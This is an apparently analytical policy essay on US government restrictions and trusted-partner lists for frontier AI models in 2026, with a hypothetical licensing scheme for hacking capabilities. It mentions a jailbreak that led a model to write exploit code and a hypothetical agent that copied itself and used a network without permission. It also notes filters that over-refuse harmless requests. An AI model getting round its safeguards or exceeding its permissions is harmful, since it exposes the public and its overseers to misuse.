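The last item let officials take part in a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had made alone when they picked members for Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The order does not define a trusted partner. It gives only the purposes of early access, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the drafters seem to have had small organisations in mind as well as large ones.

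The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, releasing or distributing new models. This is mainly about licensing models, though requiring every customer to have a permit would also restrict distribution. Like nearly all executive orders, it also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company left off a list of partners could not sue on the ground that officials had ignored the order.

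In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The government had already used compulsion against one major developer.

### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was turning off both models for everyone.

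Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. As a result, an order that restricted only foreigners also cut off Americans. A licensing system would need to have a credential for telling the two groups apart before it restricted anyone.

The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable basis. The Commerce Department, which administers most US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. It has often done this to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United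 States as an export, so the restriction could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Just Security considered it unprecedented for such a letter to bar every foreign national from a product.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic objected that the letter contained no specific details. It believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

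Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government withdrew a product from the public over an ability that anyone could get elsewhere. Officials could have checked this before sending the letter, and a law could require such a check.

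Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger Lutnick described. A foreign intelligence service could gain access by setting up an American front organisation or stealing an American's account, while the order excluded a hospital's security team in Canada. The restriction may still have made spying harder, since some foreign agents would have had to hide their nationality. But that was a small gain compared with such a broad exclusion from Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people.

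### Two lists on 26 June

Two weeks later, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he now permitted "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, citing progress in the government's daily talks with the company. An annex to the letter named the approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the secretary could change the list at any time. All the approved organisations were American, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House.

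The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but did not lift the restrictions on Fable 5. The more dangerous model therefore became available again first, which makes some sense because officials could check a short list of organisations but not the whole public.

The annex let Anthropic supply the organisations on it without an export licence. It resembled a register of licensed users, but the organisations received no licence of their own. A power company on the list could not use its approval with OpenAI, and the published passages of the letter did not oblige Anthropic to serve it.

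On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them and that OpenAI had not expected such a severe limit. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* used milder wording, saying that the company had limited the preview at the government's request and had "shared" its partners' participation with officials. OpenAI also complained that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders, among others.

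The limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. Sol was the most powerful. OpenAI described Terra as roughly comparable to GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, and Luna as its fast, cheap option. Checking Terra before a wide release may have been justified, since a new model can have unexpected abilities. But a rule that restricted hazardous capabilities rather than whole product launches would probably have let most customers use the weaker versions sooner.

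### The return to general release

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models, according to a Reuters report published by DW. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

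Anthropic had also trained a new filter with the government's help. It blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. But it also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Access to Mythos 5 stayed narrow after the export controls ended, and officials still influenced which customers got it. Anthropic restored access to the US organisations that the government had approved and continued to "coordinate with the government" on adding other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

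OpenAI got its permission a little later. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The table shows who could use each model during the five weeks after Anthropic's launch.

| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
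| 9 to 12 June | A few Glasswing partners | The public | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved US organisations | No customers | About 20 approved companies |
| From 1 July | Approved US organisations, with more under discussion | The public | Approved companies, then a broad launch after the green light of 8 July |

The government mainly delayed access to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Once each model went on general release, people could use it without showing good character or a legitimate need. The lists determined who got access first, which can be valuable in security. A bank that gets a strong model two weeks before everyone else can patch its systems before attackers have the same tool, and a security vendor with early access can win customers from rivals who are still waiting.

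### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, so that companies do not duplicate work and the most urgent repairs come first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run it in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a summary by the law firm K&L Gates.

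Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the plans as saying that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. The order's section on the clearinghouse doesn't mention access to models, and the choice of trusted partners appears in a different section. The source may have been describing an informal arrangement, or may have confused the clearinghouse with the selection of trusted partners.

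By early August the administration had finished the framework that the order required. It presented the framework to selected companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the contents. The models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day government review, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

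These are sensible precautions against theft, but they concern the period before trusted partners get a model. Axios could not establish who would qualify as a partner, or whether any foreign government would. Companies that had not been invited did not know what the framework contained. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns that included which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

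### How a company became a trusted partner

The public record contains no application form, eligibility rules or deadline for a decision. It suggests that a provider first had to want a company as an early user, and the government then had to approve the company. OpenAI executives told a reporter that they could not share how the White House was approving customers, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

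The first lists suggest three likely criteria. O'Brien reported that Anthropic described the organisations approved for Mythos 5 as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They were American, and Lutnick's department had assessed the risk of "diversion", meaning that the model might reach someone else. Each criterion is reasonable, but nobody outside the process could tell how officials weighed them or whether a company that met all three could still be refused.

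Businesses were eager to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but found that nobody outside the administration understood the programme. This favours companies with lobbyists in Washington, who can informally ask officials what the officials want.

Suppose a 12-person firm in Ohio protects the computers of 40 rural hospitals. The order was supposed to help defenders like this. The firm could have asked OpenAI for access to GPT-5.6 in June, but if it heard nothing, it could not have known whether OpenAI had left it off the list or the government had removed it. It would have been given no reasons to respond to and no official to write to. Approval would have covered only GPT-5.6, so the firm would have had to start again with Anthropic for Mythos 5.

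Government approval did not replace provider discretion in this process. It added a second gatekeeper, and each could blame the other for a refusal.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests of models than for the choice of customers. Publishing the NSA's tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, or show foreign governments which abilities American agencies most fear. Customers do not need to see the tests, so the government could keep them classified and still publish a page of conditions for partners, such as defending critical infrastructure, controlling their staff's accounts and reporting misuse. Front organisations would learn from that page too, but the select agent and explosives programmes publish far more detailed conditions and check applicants against them.

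### Whether participation was voluntary

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But two other people told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could have the latest models, and one of them expected future launches to require the government's explicit approval of the partners.

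The official's description fits the text of the executive order, but not the letter of 12 June, which had the force of export law. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. No known legal order stopped OpenAI from releasing it to everyone, but the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and told staff that it was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

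The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the threat of export controls makes the framework "voluntary in name only" and that the arrangement amounts to a licensing system for models. It says OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this explanation, since OpenAI's limited launch came exactly two weeks after the order against Anthropic. But OpenAI had been briefing officials on the new model since before that order, so it might have accepted some delay anyway. It also expected cooperation to be the quickest way to a general release, and it received permission for one within two weeks.

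Anthropic and OpenAI both complied with requests in June, though each objected publicly. A refusal would better test whether the framework is voluntary.

The government's control over customers has been narrower than CNBC's sources expected. Their account left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak uncertain, but in December the companies running them were still vetting applicants themselves, and the government was involved only in Anthropic's top tier. Both companies may still need the government's agreement on who gets an unreleased model, which is the arrangement the executive order describes.

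### Warnings of favouritism

On the day Trump signed the order, The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* reported a warning from Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, that involving officials in the choice of partners could let them use access as a weapon. He also called the order imperfect but a step in the right direction.

The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Before an election, the administration could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Or a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested. The think tank does not allege that either has happened. It argues that nobody outside the government could find out, which is true as long as the criteria and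 the lists stay secret. The think tank is a partisan critic of this president, but its argument would apply equally to a Democratic president.

In February the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were still fighting over this in court at the time of the June order. Just Security reported speculation that the order was another attack on Anthropic, since it was unclear why officials had singled out the company's models. The Center for American Progress shares the concern, but concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

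The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that Anthropic was not the only target. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before its launch rather than issuing an order afterwards. This could reflect favouritism, but it could also be a matter of timing, because officials learned of the jailbreak when Fable 5 was already public and OpenAI still had time to change its plans. The officials' records might show which explanation is right, but it would have been much easier to tell if they had published a reasoned decision in each case.

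Other critics worried more about losing ground to China than about fairness. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, had accused Anthropic's chief executive of announcing that he had built a "cyber weapon", but Sacks opposed the restrictions. He warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". A list of approved American customers does little to contain an ability that a foreign company offers to anyone, and on 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

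US policy immediately affected allies. Chatham House called it volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance. A British or Japanese infrastructure operator could lose access to a model overnight because of a letter it had no right to see. Some operators might reasonably prefer a weaker model that they can rely on.

### Congress and proposals for a legal process

Members of Congress have mostly asked questions. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from the Office of Representative Liccardo, called the order against Anthropic a significant new use of export controls, with implications for the rest of the industry. In August, Senate Democrats criticised the administration's approach as unpredictable (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Several senators also wrote to the administration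 asking for information about the framework.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, affected parties could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. The think tank cites the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. Those bills mainly cover developers' duties and would not settle how officials choose a model's first customers.

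Anthropic and OpenAI also want a legal process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It has also asked for rules that apply equally to all leading developers and give cyber defenders certainty about access. OpenAI wants a "repeatable process" for future releases. Both companies would benefit commercially from predictable rules, and neither has proposed giving licensed customers a right to buy.

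Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to intervene, but they would need to check the scores themselves because the companies have an interest in low ones.

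### Discretion without a licence

The US government's approval of AI customers in 2026 is a poor test of a fixed-criteria licence such as the US explosives permit, because it had almost none of that permit's features. The administration's lists of customers were closer to New York's old discretionary gun permits, but with fewer protections. New York at least had an application procedure and a stated test, yet some of its officers still took bribes. There is no evidence of bribery in the choice of trusted partners, but a secret list creates a similar temptation when a place on it is valuable.

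Excluded customers also had weak legal remedies. The export-control statute exempts most decisions under it from the law people ordinarily use to sue federal agencies, though they could still argue that an order violated the Constitution. A customer left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would have had even less to challenge, because the decision was formally OpenAI's.

Like the gun permits, the lists provide little evidence of how well officials can spot dangerous users. Admitting only about 20 companies would keep out nearly every attacker even if officials had chosen them at random.

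Public bodies are not always slower than providers. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, though it moved that quickly partly by skipping the steps that protect people from mistakes, such as showing its evidence to the company first.

The rules for the DEA's immediate suspensions show that emergency powers can work differently. A law for AI could let officials restrict a hazardous capability at once for, say, 14 days. The restriction would then lapse unless they had given the provider their evidence and persuaded an independent judge to extend it. Licensed users who had done nothing wrong could keep their access in the meantime, unless the danger came from the model itself.

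## A worked user licence for AI

Existing proposals for vetting AI users would still let providers turn away people whom a public body had approved. This scheme would remove most of that discretion. It is a hypothetical example for the United States and covers one hazardous capability, advanced hacking. Several parts resemble existing rules, as the table shows, but the duty to serve, the numbers and the overall combination are invented.

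| Part | Rule in the example | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted capabilities | A public list names each ability, such as writing working exploits for flaws that have no patch yet, and sets a test for it | Lists of drugs and pathogens |
| Eligibility | Adults with a verified identity, proof of security work, no disqualifying conviction and no entry on a sanctions list | US explosives permit |
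| Decision | Within 30 days, with written reasons for a refusal and an appeal to a judge | US explosives permit, which allows 90 days |
| Credential | A digital licence that the provider checks with the authority at each sign-in | Sellers' checks on buyers of the most dangerous radioactive materials |
| Duty to serve | A provider that sells the ability to any customer must sell it to every licence holder at the same prices | None in the drug, explosives, pathogen or gun laws |
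| Exceptions | The provider may suspend a user on specific evidence of misuse, but must report this within 24 hours | Reports of suspicious chemical purchases |
| Revocation | The authority decides within ten days whether the suspension stands, and may revoke the licence | The DEA's immediate suspensions |

### One researcher's application

Suppose Ana works alone in New Mexico, looking for flaws in open-source software that hospitals use. An ordinary model helps her find flaws but refuses to write the exploits that would show which are serious. OpenAI and Anthropic reserve exploit-writing access mainly for organisations. Under the scheme, she applies to the authority herself and needs no employer to vouch for her.

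Ana sends her passport details and fingerprints. To prove that she does security work, she can show a recognised certificate, a year in a security job, or two software flaws that she reported and the maintainers confirmed. She chooses to show the two flaws. The official writes to the maintainers at the addresses on their projects' own websites, because an impostor could supply false addresses. The official may not consider whether Ana's research is important or whether the country already has enough people doing it.

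Her record shows an arrest at a protest but no conviction, so the official must ignore the arrest. If the official had found something alarming that was not on the list of disqualifications, such as a recent threat against a hospital, the authority would have had to persuade a judge within the same 30 days before it could refuse her. This allows for unusual cases without letting officials refuse people on a hunch.

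Ana gets her licence on day 24. If the authority had missed its deadline, she could have asked a judge to order a decision within a week. Approving overdue applications automatically would be simpler, but attackers could exploit that by flooding the office with applications.

She then signs up with a provider, which has two working days to give her access. The provider can charge its usual price, require a security key and keep records of her use, but it can't reject her for working alone.

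Requiring proof of security work would not stop a skilled criminal, who could easily report two flaws, but it would slow anyone trying to invent fake researchers in bulk. That may be enough to justify the requirement. The authority should drop it if it excludes many honest beginners and hardly any impostors.

### How many people the check would stop

Suppose 100,000 people apply, ten of them malicious, and the check refuses 60 percent of the malicious applicants and 1 percent of the honest ones. It would refuse six malicious people and about 1,000 honest ones, and license four malicious people and about 99,000 honest ones. These numbers are invented, and the real error rates could be much better or worse.

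Only about one in 170 of the people refused would be malicious, so a refusal would be very weak evidence that somebody is dangerous. The authority should not pass refusals on to employers or other agencies as a warning.

If 100 applicants were malicious instead of ten, and nothing else changed, the authority would stop 60 of them and license 40. It would still refuse about 1,000 honest people, or about 17 for each malicious applicant it stopped, compared with 167 in the first case. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on how many applicants are malicious, which nobody knows.

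Monitoring would have to catch the malicious users who passed the original check, but it would also make mistakes. If providers wrongly suspended one honest user in 1,000 each month, about 99 people would lose access each month. That is nearly 1,200 a year, more than the number of honest people the original check would turn away. The rules for suspending users therefore deserve at least as much care as the rules for admitting them.

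### Real licences for fake companies

Screening licence applicants carefully achieves little if sellers cannot recognise a forged licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 39 states license hospitals, builders and others to keep radioactive materials, which terrorists could scatter with a "dirty bomb". Since 2007, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, have tested this system three times by posing as buyers.

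*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes the first test. The investigators registered two fake companies, and the NRC gave one of them a genuine licence four weeks after it applied. An examiner had asked the company to promise to bring its machines back to its office between construction jobs. It had no office, but the investigators faxed the promise. They then altered the licence to remove its limit on quantity, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them, one offering a discount for buying more. The other company had applied to a state, but the investigators withdrew the application because the examiner wanted to visit its premises.

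By the next test, officials were supposed to visit all unknown applicants. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators rented empty premises for three fake companies and did nothing to make the sites look like working businesses. At two of the sites, officials asked enough questions to refuse a licence. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances and handed over the licence at the end of the visit, as NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* acknowledges. The investigators used the real licence to order radioactive material from one supplier and an altered copy for a second order. The combined material would have fallen into a more dangerous category than the licence allowed.

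Investigators forged a licence for the test in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). Two sellers accepted it and shipped the radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery. According to the NRC, a third order failed because the forgery was discovered. Sellers of larger quantities must check a licence with the regulator or its database, but for this quantity a copy from the buyer was enough.

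The NRC drafted a rule to require such checks for smaller quantities too, but it failed in March 2024 when the commissioners split two to two. GAO reported no further action as of March 2026, and the NRC had postponed its work on anti-forgery features such as QR codes. The two agencies disagree about the danger because the NRC considers immediate deaths and injuries from radiation, while GAO also counts evacuations and clean-up costs. A 2019 accident with a smaller quantity at the University of Washington cost $156 million. GAO has the better case, since phoning the regulator is little trouble for a seller.

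GAO made too few attempts to measure how often real criminals would succeed, but its tests show that a public authority can leave a known gap open for 19 years.

### Checking a credential

An AI provider can check a licence more easily than a seller of radioactive machines can. When Ana signs in, the provider sends a random number to her security key, which signs it to prove she has the key. The provider then asks the authority's server whether her licence is valid and what it covers. An attacker could not change the licence's limits by altering a document, because the limits are stored on the server. A revoked licence would stop working at the next sign-in.

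A server outage could also lock out every licensed defender in the country. To prevent this, providers could rely on the server's last valid answer for up to 24 hours.

None of this would stop a front organisation that had tricked the authority into issuing a genuine licence, as the investigators did in 2007 and 2016, because the check would only confirm that the licence was real. The official in the example therefore contacts the maintainers independently instead of accepting Ana's word.

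### Shared accounts and AI agents

Ana could sign in with her key and then type requests for an unlicensed friend. The scheme would require a separate licence for each person in a team, and the provider could ask users to touch their key again before each restricted task. These steps would make stolen accounts less useful but couldn't stop a licensed user from helping someone else. The authority could revoke Ana's licence if it found out.

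AI agents make responsibility harder to trace. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical man who lets an agent improve his slow internet connection. The agent creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can work out which agent was responsible.

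To connect every action by an AI to a human, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run. The company could act only by using a digital certificate, and the agent in charge could pass limited permissions to other agents. A user licence could use the same kind of certificate without the new company. For example, Ana could give her main agent permission to test two named programs until Friday. The agent could pass on all or part of that permission to other agents, but could not add a third program or extend the deadline.

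The licence holder would answer for whatever her agents did with her permission. But revoking her licence for every mistake an agent made while she slept would be harsh. A better rule would punish her only if she had set careless limits or ignored a warning. Under either rule, an agent could still pass a finished exploit to an unlicensed agent elsewhere, and the credential check would not detect it.

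### Keeping the list up to date

The public list would contain abilities rather than models. Before selling a new model, a provider would run the authority's test for each ability on the list. Ana's licence would cover every model with the abilities listed on it, so she would not need a new licence each time a company updated a model.

Changing the list would be harder. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before adopting it, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that this may be too slow for AI. The Commerce Department's export-control letters avoid this delay because they need no public comment, as Lawfare explains. As a compromise, the authority could add an ability to the list immediately, but the restriction would lapse after 90 days unless the authority had consulted the public and adopted a permanent rule.

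Existing licence holders would need to be able to keep working during those 90 days. Their licences could automatically cover the new ability if it were closely related to one already covered. Otherwise an urgent addition to the list would cut off defenders along with everybody else, as the June 2026 order did.

### Foreign researchers

Many people who maintain important open-source software live outside the United States. The scheme could accept foreigners who supply police records from their own countries, and recognise licences from governments with similar checks. But a hostile government could license its own hackers, so somebody would have to decide which governments to trust.

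That decision would be political and unfair to honest people from the excluded countries. Publishing a list of countries would still be better than letting each official treat a foreign name as suspicious.

The law should also explicitly cover access to hosted models. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that neither the export statute nor its regulations establish that such access counts as an export. The government's power to restrict foreign users under existing law is therefore open to challenge.

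### A register worth stealing

A register of 99,000 people with access to powerful hacking tools would be valuable to spies and criminals. They could use it to choose whom to blackmail or whose security key to steal. The US government has failed to protect similar records before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

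The authority could reduce the damage by keeping less information. It needs to know who Ana is, but it does not need a lasting record of which software she studies. It could delete her supporting documents once the time for appeals had passed, and keep the register closed to the public. It could also give each provider a different number for her, so that two providers could not compare records and find that they shared a customer.

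Separate numbers would make some attacks harder to detect. A malicious user could ask one provider to find a flaw and another to write the exploit, much as GAO's investigators divided their orders between sellers. The authority could therefore match a user's numbers when a provider reported that user, but could not search everyone's activity for signs of misuse.

### Open-weight models

A licence check works only while the model stays on a provider's computers, where the provider can check every user and immediately stop serving any of them. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses that control once it publishes a model's trained parameters. Hosted models therefore seem easier to license than software that people download, although Tech Policy Press suggests that access to them may be harder to regulate.

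In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. For AI abilities in general, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The cyber estimates are more relevant to this licence.

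If the gap is six months, restricting a new ability keeps it from attackers who are willing to wait for only about that long. Ana would spend up to a sixth of that time waiting for her licence. This is a strong reason to license people before a new ability appears, so that they can use it on the first day.

Attackers can already do serious damage with open-weight models. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in another evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker who can use such a model does not need to deceive a licensing office.

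*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) goes too far, because defenders who get the stronger model first can fix many flaws in a few months. But the benefit depends on how quickly they install the fixes. A hospital that updates its software once a year would gain little from a six-month head start.

The licence requirement for an ability should end once open-weight models also have that ability. Otherwise, honest users might have to keep applying for permission to use something that criminals could download. Under the scheme, the authority tests the leading open-weight models every month and has 30 days to remove an ability from the list once one of them passes the test for it. The test could include a budget, since an exploit that costs $1,000 is a greater threat than one that costs $1 million.

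The law could also require companies that host open-weight models to check licences. That would inconvenience attackers who rent access, but not those who run a model on their own machines. Large models need expensive hardware, so the rule might delay small criminal groups, but it would do very little against a foreign intelligence service.

### Free speech and permits without standards

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits officials' discretion when they license speech. In 1963 Fred Shuttlesworth, a minister, helped lead 52 people on a civil-rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city could refuse permits for reasons as vague as "decency, good order, morals or convenience", and a commissioner had made clear that Shuttlesworth would never get one. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and held that a licence for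 speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". One justice added that permit decisions must come quickly, because a permit for a Good Friday march is useless if it arrives after Easter.

The Supreme Court's *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co* (1988) applied this rule to newspapers. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor decide which publishers could put newspaper boxes on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for a refusal, but "it is not in the public interest" would have been enough. The Court struck down this discretion by four votes to three, although the newspaper had never applied for a permit.

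The majority worried that a newspaper might avoid criticising the mayor to get its permit, and that without standards a court could hardly tell a fair refusal from a biased one. It also rejected the argument that a city with the power to ban all newspaper boxes could license them however it liked. Unlike a complete ban, which treats every newspaper alike, unlimited discretion lets an official favour friendly ones.

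It is uncertain whether this rule would cover a licence to use AI. The Court limited it to laws closely enough connected to expression. It does not normally apply to building permits, which officials can rarely use for censorship, or to permits for soft-drink machines.

Some writers think that using AI is clearly expressive. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source. The digital-rights group EFF argues that freedom of expression requires access to AI tools, and compares restrictions on them with the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. In one of the encryption cases, a district court agreed with Daniel Bernstein that needing a licence to publish his software restrained his speech. Mark and Scher point out that the case is not binding precedent. They expect courts to protect text that people create with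 AI, but still let the government restrict access to models if its procedures are sound.

How a court would treat the licence probably depends on how much it covers. People use general-purpose models to write political leaflets and novels, so a licence for any powerful model would look much like a permit for newspaper boxes. A licence to produce working exploits is closer to a building permit, because an exploit mainly acts on a computer. But researchers also publish exploits to explain flaws to each other, and a court might give that some weight.

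Renewals could also cause trouble. In the newspaper case, the Court worried that annual permits would let the mayor judge publishers by what they had already printed. If officials could read Ana's blog before renewing her licence, she might hesitate to criticise the government's security.

If a court decides that the rule applies, the scheme should still satisfy it, because officials must follow published criteria, meet a deadline and give reasons. Giving reasons would not be enough on its own, and a law that only told officials to choose "trusted partners" would be much easier to challenge.

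The First Amendment restrains the government, so Ana could not use this rule against a provider. Barthold argues that the amendment protects AI companies' choices about training data and safeguards as a form of editorial control. If courts agreed, a provider could claim that a duty to serve interferes with its speech. The duty would be easier to defend if it governed only who may buy an existing service and left the provider free to decide how the model answers.

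### When a provider sees danger

Three months after getting her licence, Ana asks the model to try an exploit on a hospital's live server. She has the hospital's written permission, but the provider does not know that, and her request looks exactly like an attack. The provider must be free to stop her immediately, because a real attacker could disable the hospital while the provider waited for the authority to decide.

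That freedom restores some of the discretion that the duty to serve was meant to remove. A provider could use it against a competitor's staff or a customer who complains too much. Even a well-meaning provider might suspend people too readily for fear of lawsuits, as drug distributors did with pharmacies. The table compares ways to limit the problem.

| Limit | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
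| Block only the request | The provider refuses the dangerous task but leaves the user's other access in place | An attacker can reword the request and try again |
| Report and review | The provider suspends the user and sends its evidence to the authority, which has ten days to decide | Officials may defer to the provider's technical knowledge |
| Audits | The authority compares suspension rates for similar users | Bias shows up only after many cases |
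| Compensation | The provider pays users whom it suspends without evidence | The provider may hesitate when a threat is real |
| Legal protection | The provider is not liable for harm by a licensed user whom it served in good faith | The provider has less reason to watch for misuse |

Blocking the request is the mildest response and should usually come first. It would be enough for Ana, who could upload the hospital's letter and ask again. Repeatedly rewording a blocked request, or attacking several unrelated targets, would justify suspending the user.

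If the authority misses its ten-day deadline on a suspension, the scheme restores the user's access unless a judge grants an extension. This is the most important choice in the suspension rules. Restoring access automatically might let an attacker back in because the office was busy, but continuing the suspension could let the provider exclude a user for months for the same reason. A small office should be able to meet the deadline in nearly every case, given the roughly 100 wrongful suspensions a month in the earlier example, plus the justified ones.

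The rule for compensation should be narrow. A provider that stopped Ana because of her request to attack a live server would have made a reasonable mistake and should owe her nothing, but one that suspended her without being able to point to any request should pay her. Legal protection for serving licensed users should also depend on the provider having monitored them properly, because otherwise it would reward companies for ignoring misuse.

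Warning other providers about a suspension could turn one company's mistake into a complete ban, as with shared exclusion lists. But without a warning, a real attacker could move to the next company within minutes. The authority could send an immediate warning only for the most serious evidence, such as an attack already under way, and otherwise wait until it has made its own decision.

A provider could also avoid the duty to serve without suspending anyone. It might give an unwanted customer slower service or a model that refuses too many harmless requests, and blame its safety filters. The customer would find this hard to prove. The authority could test for it by borrowing GAO's method and having investigators pose as two licensed researchers, one independent and one from a large company, who send the provider the same requests.
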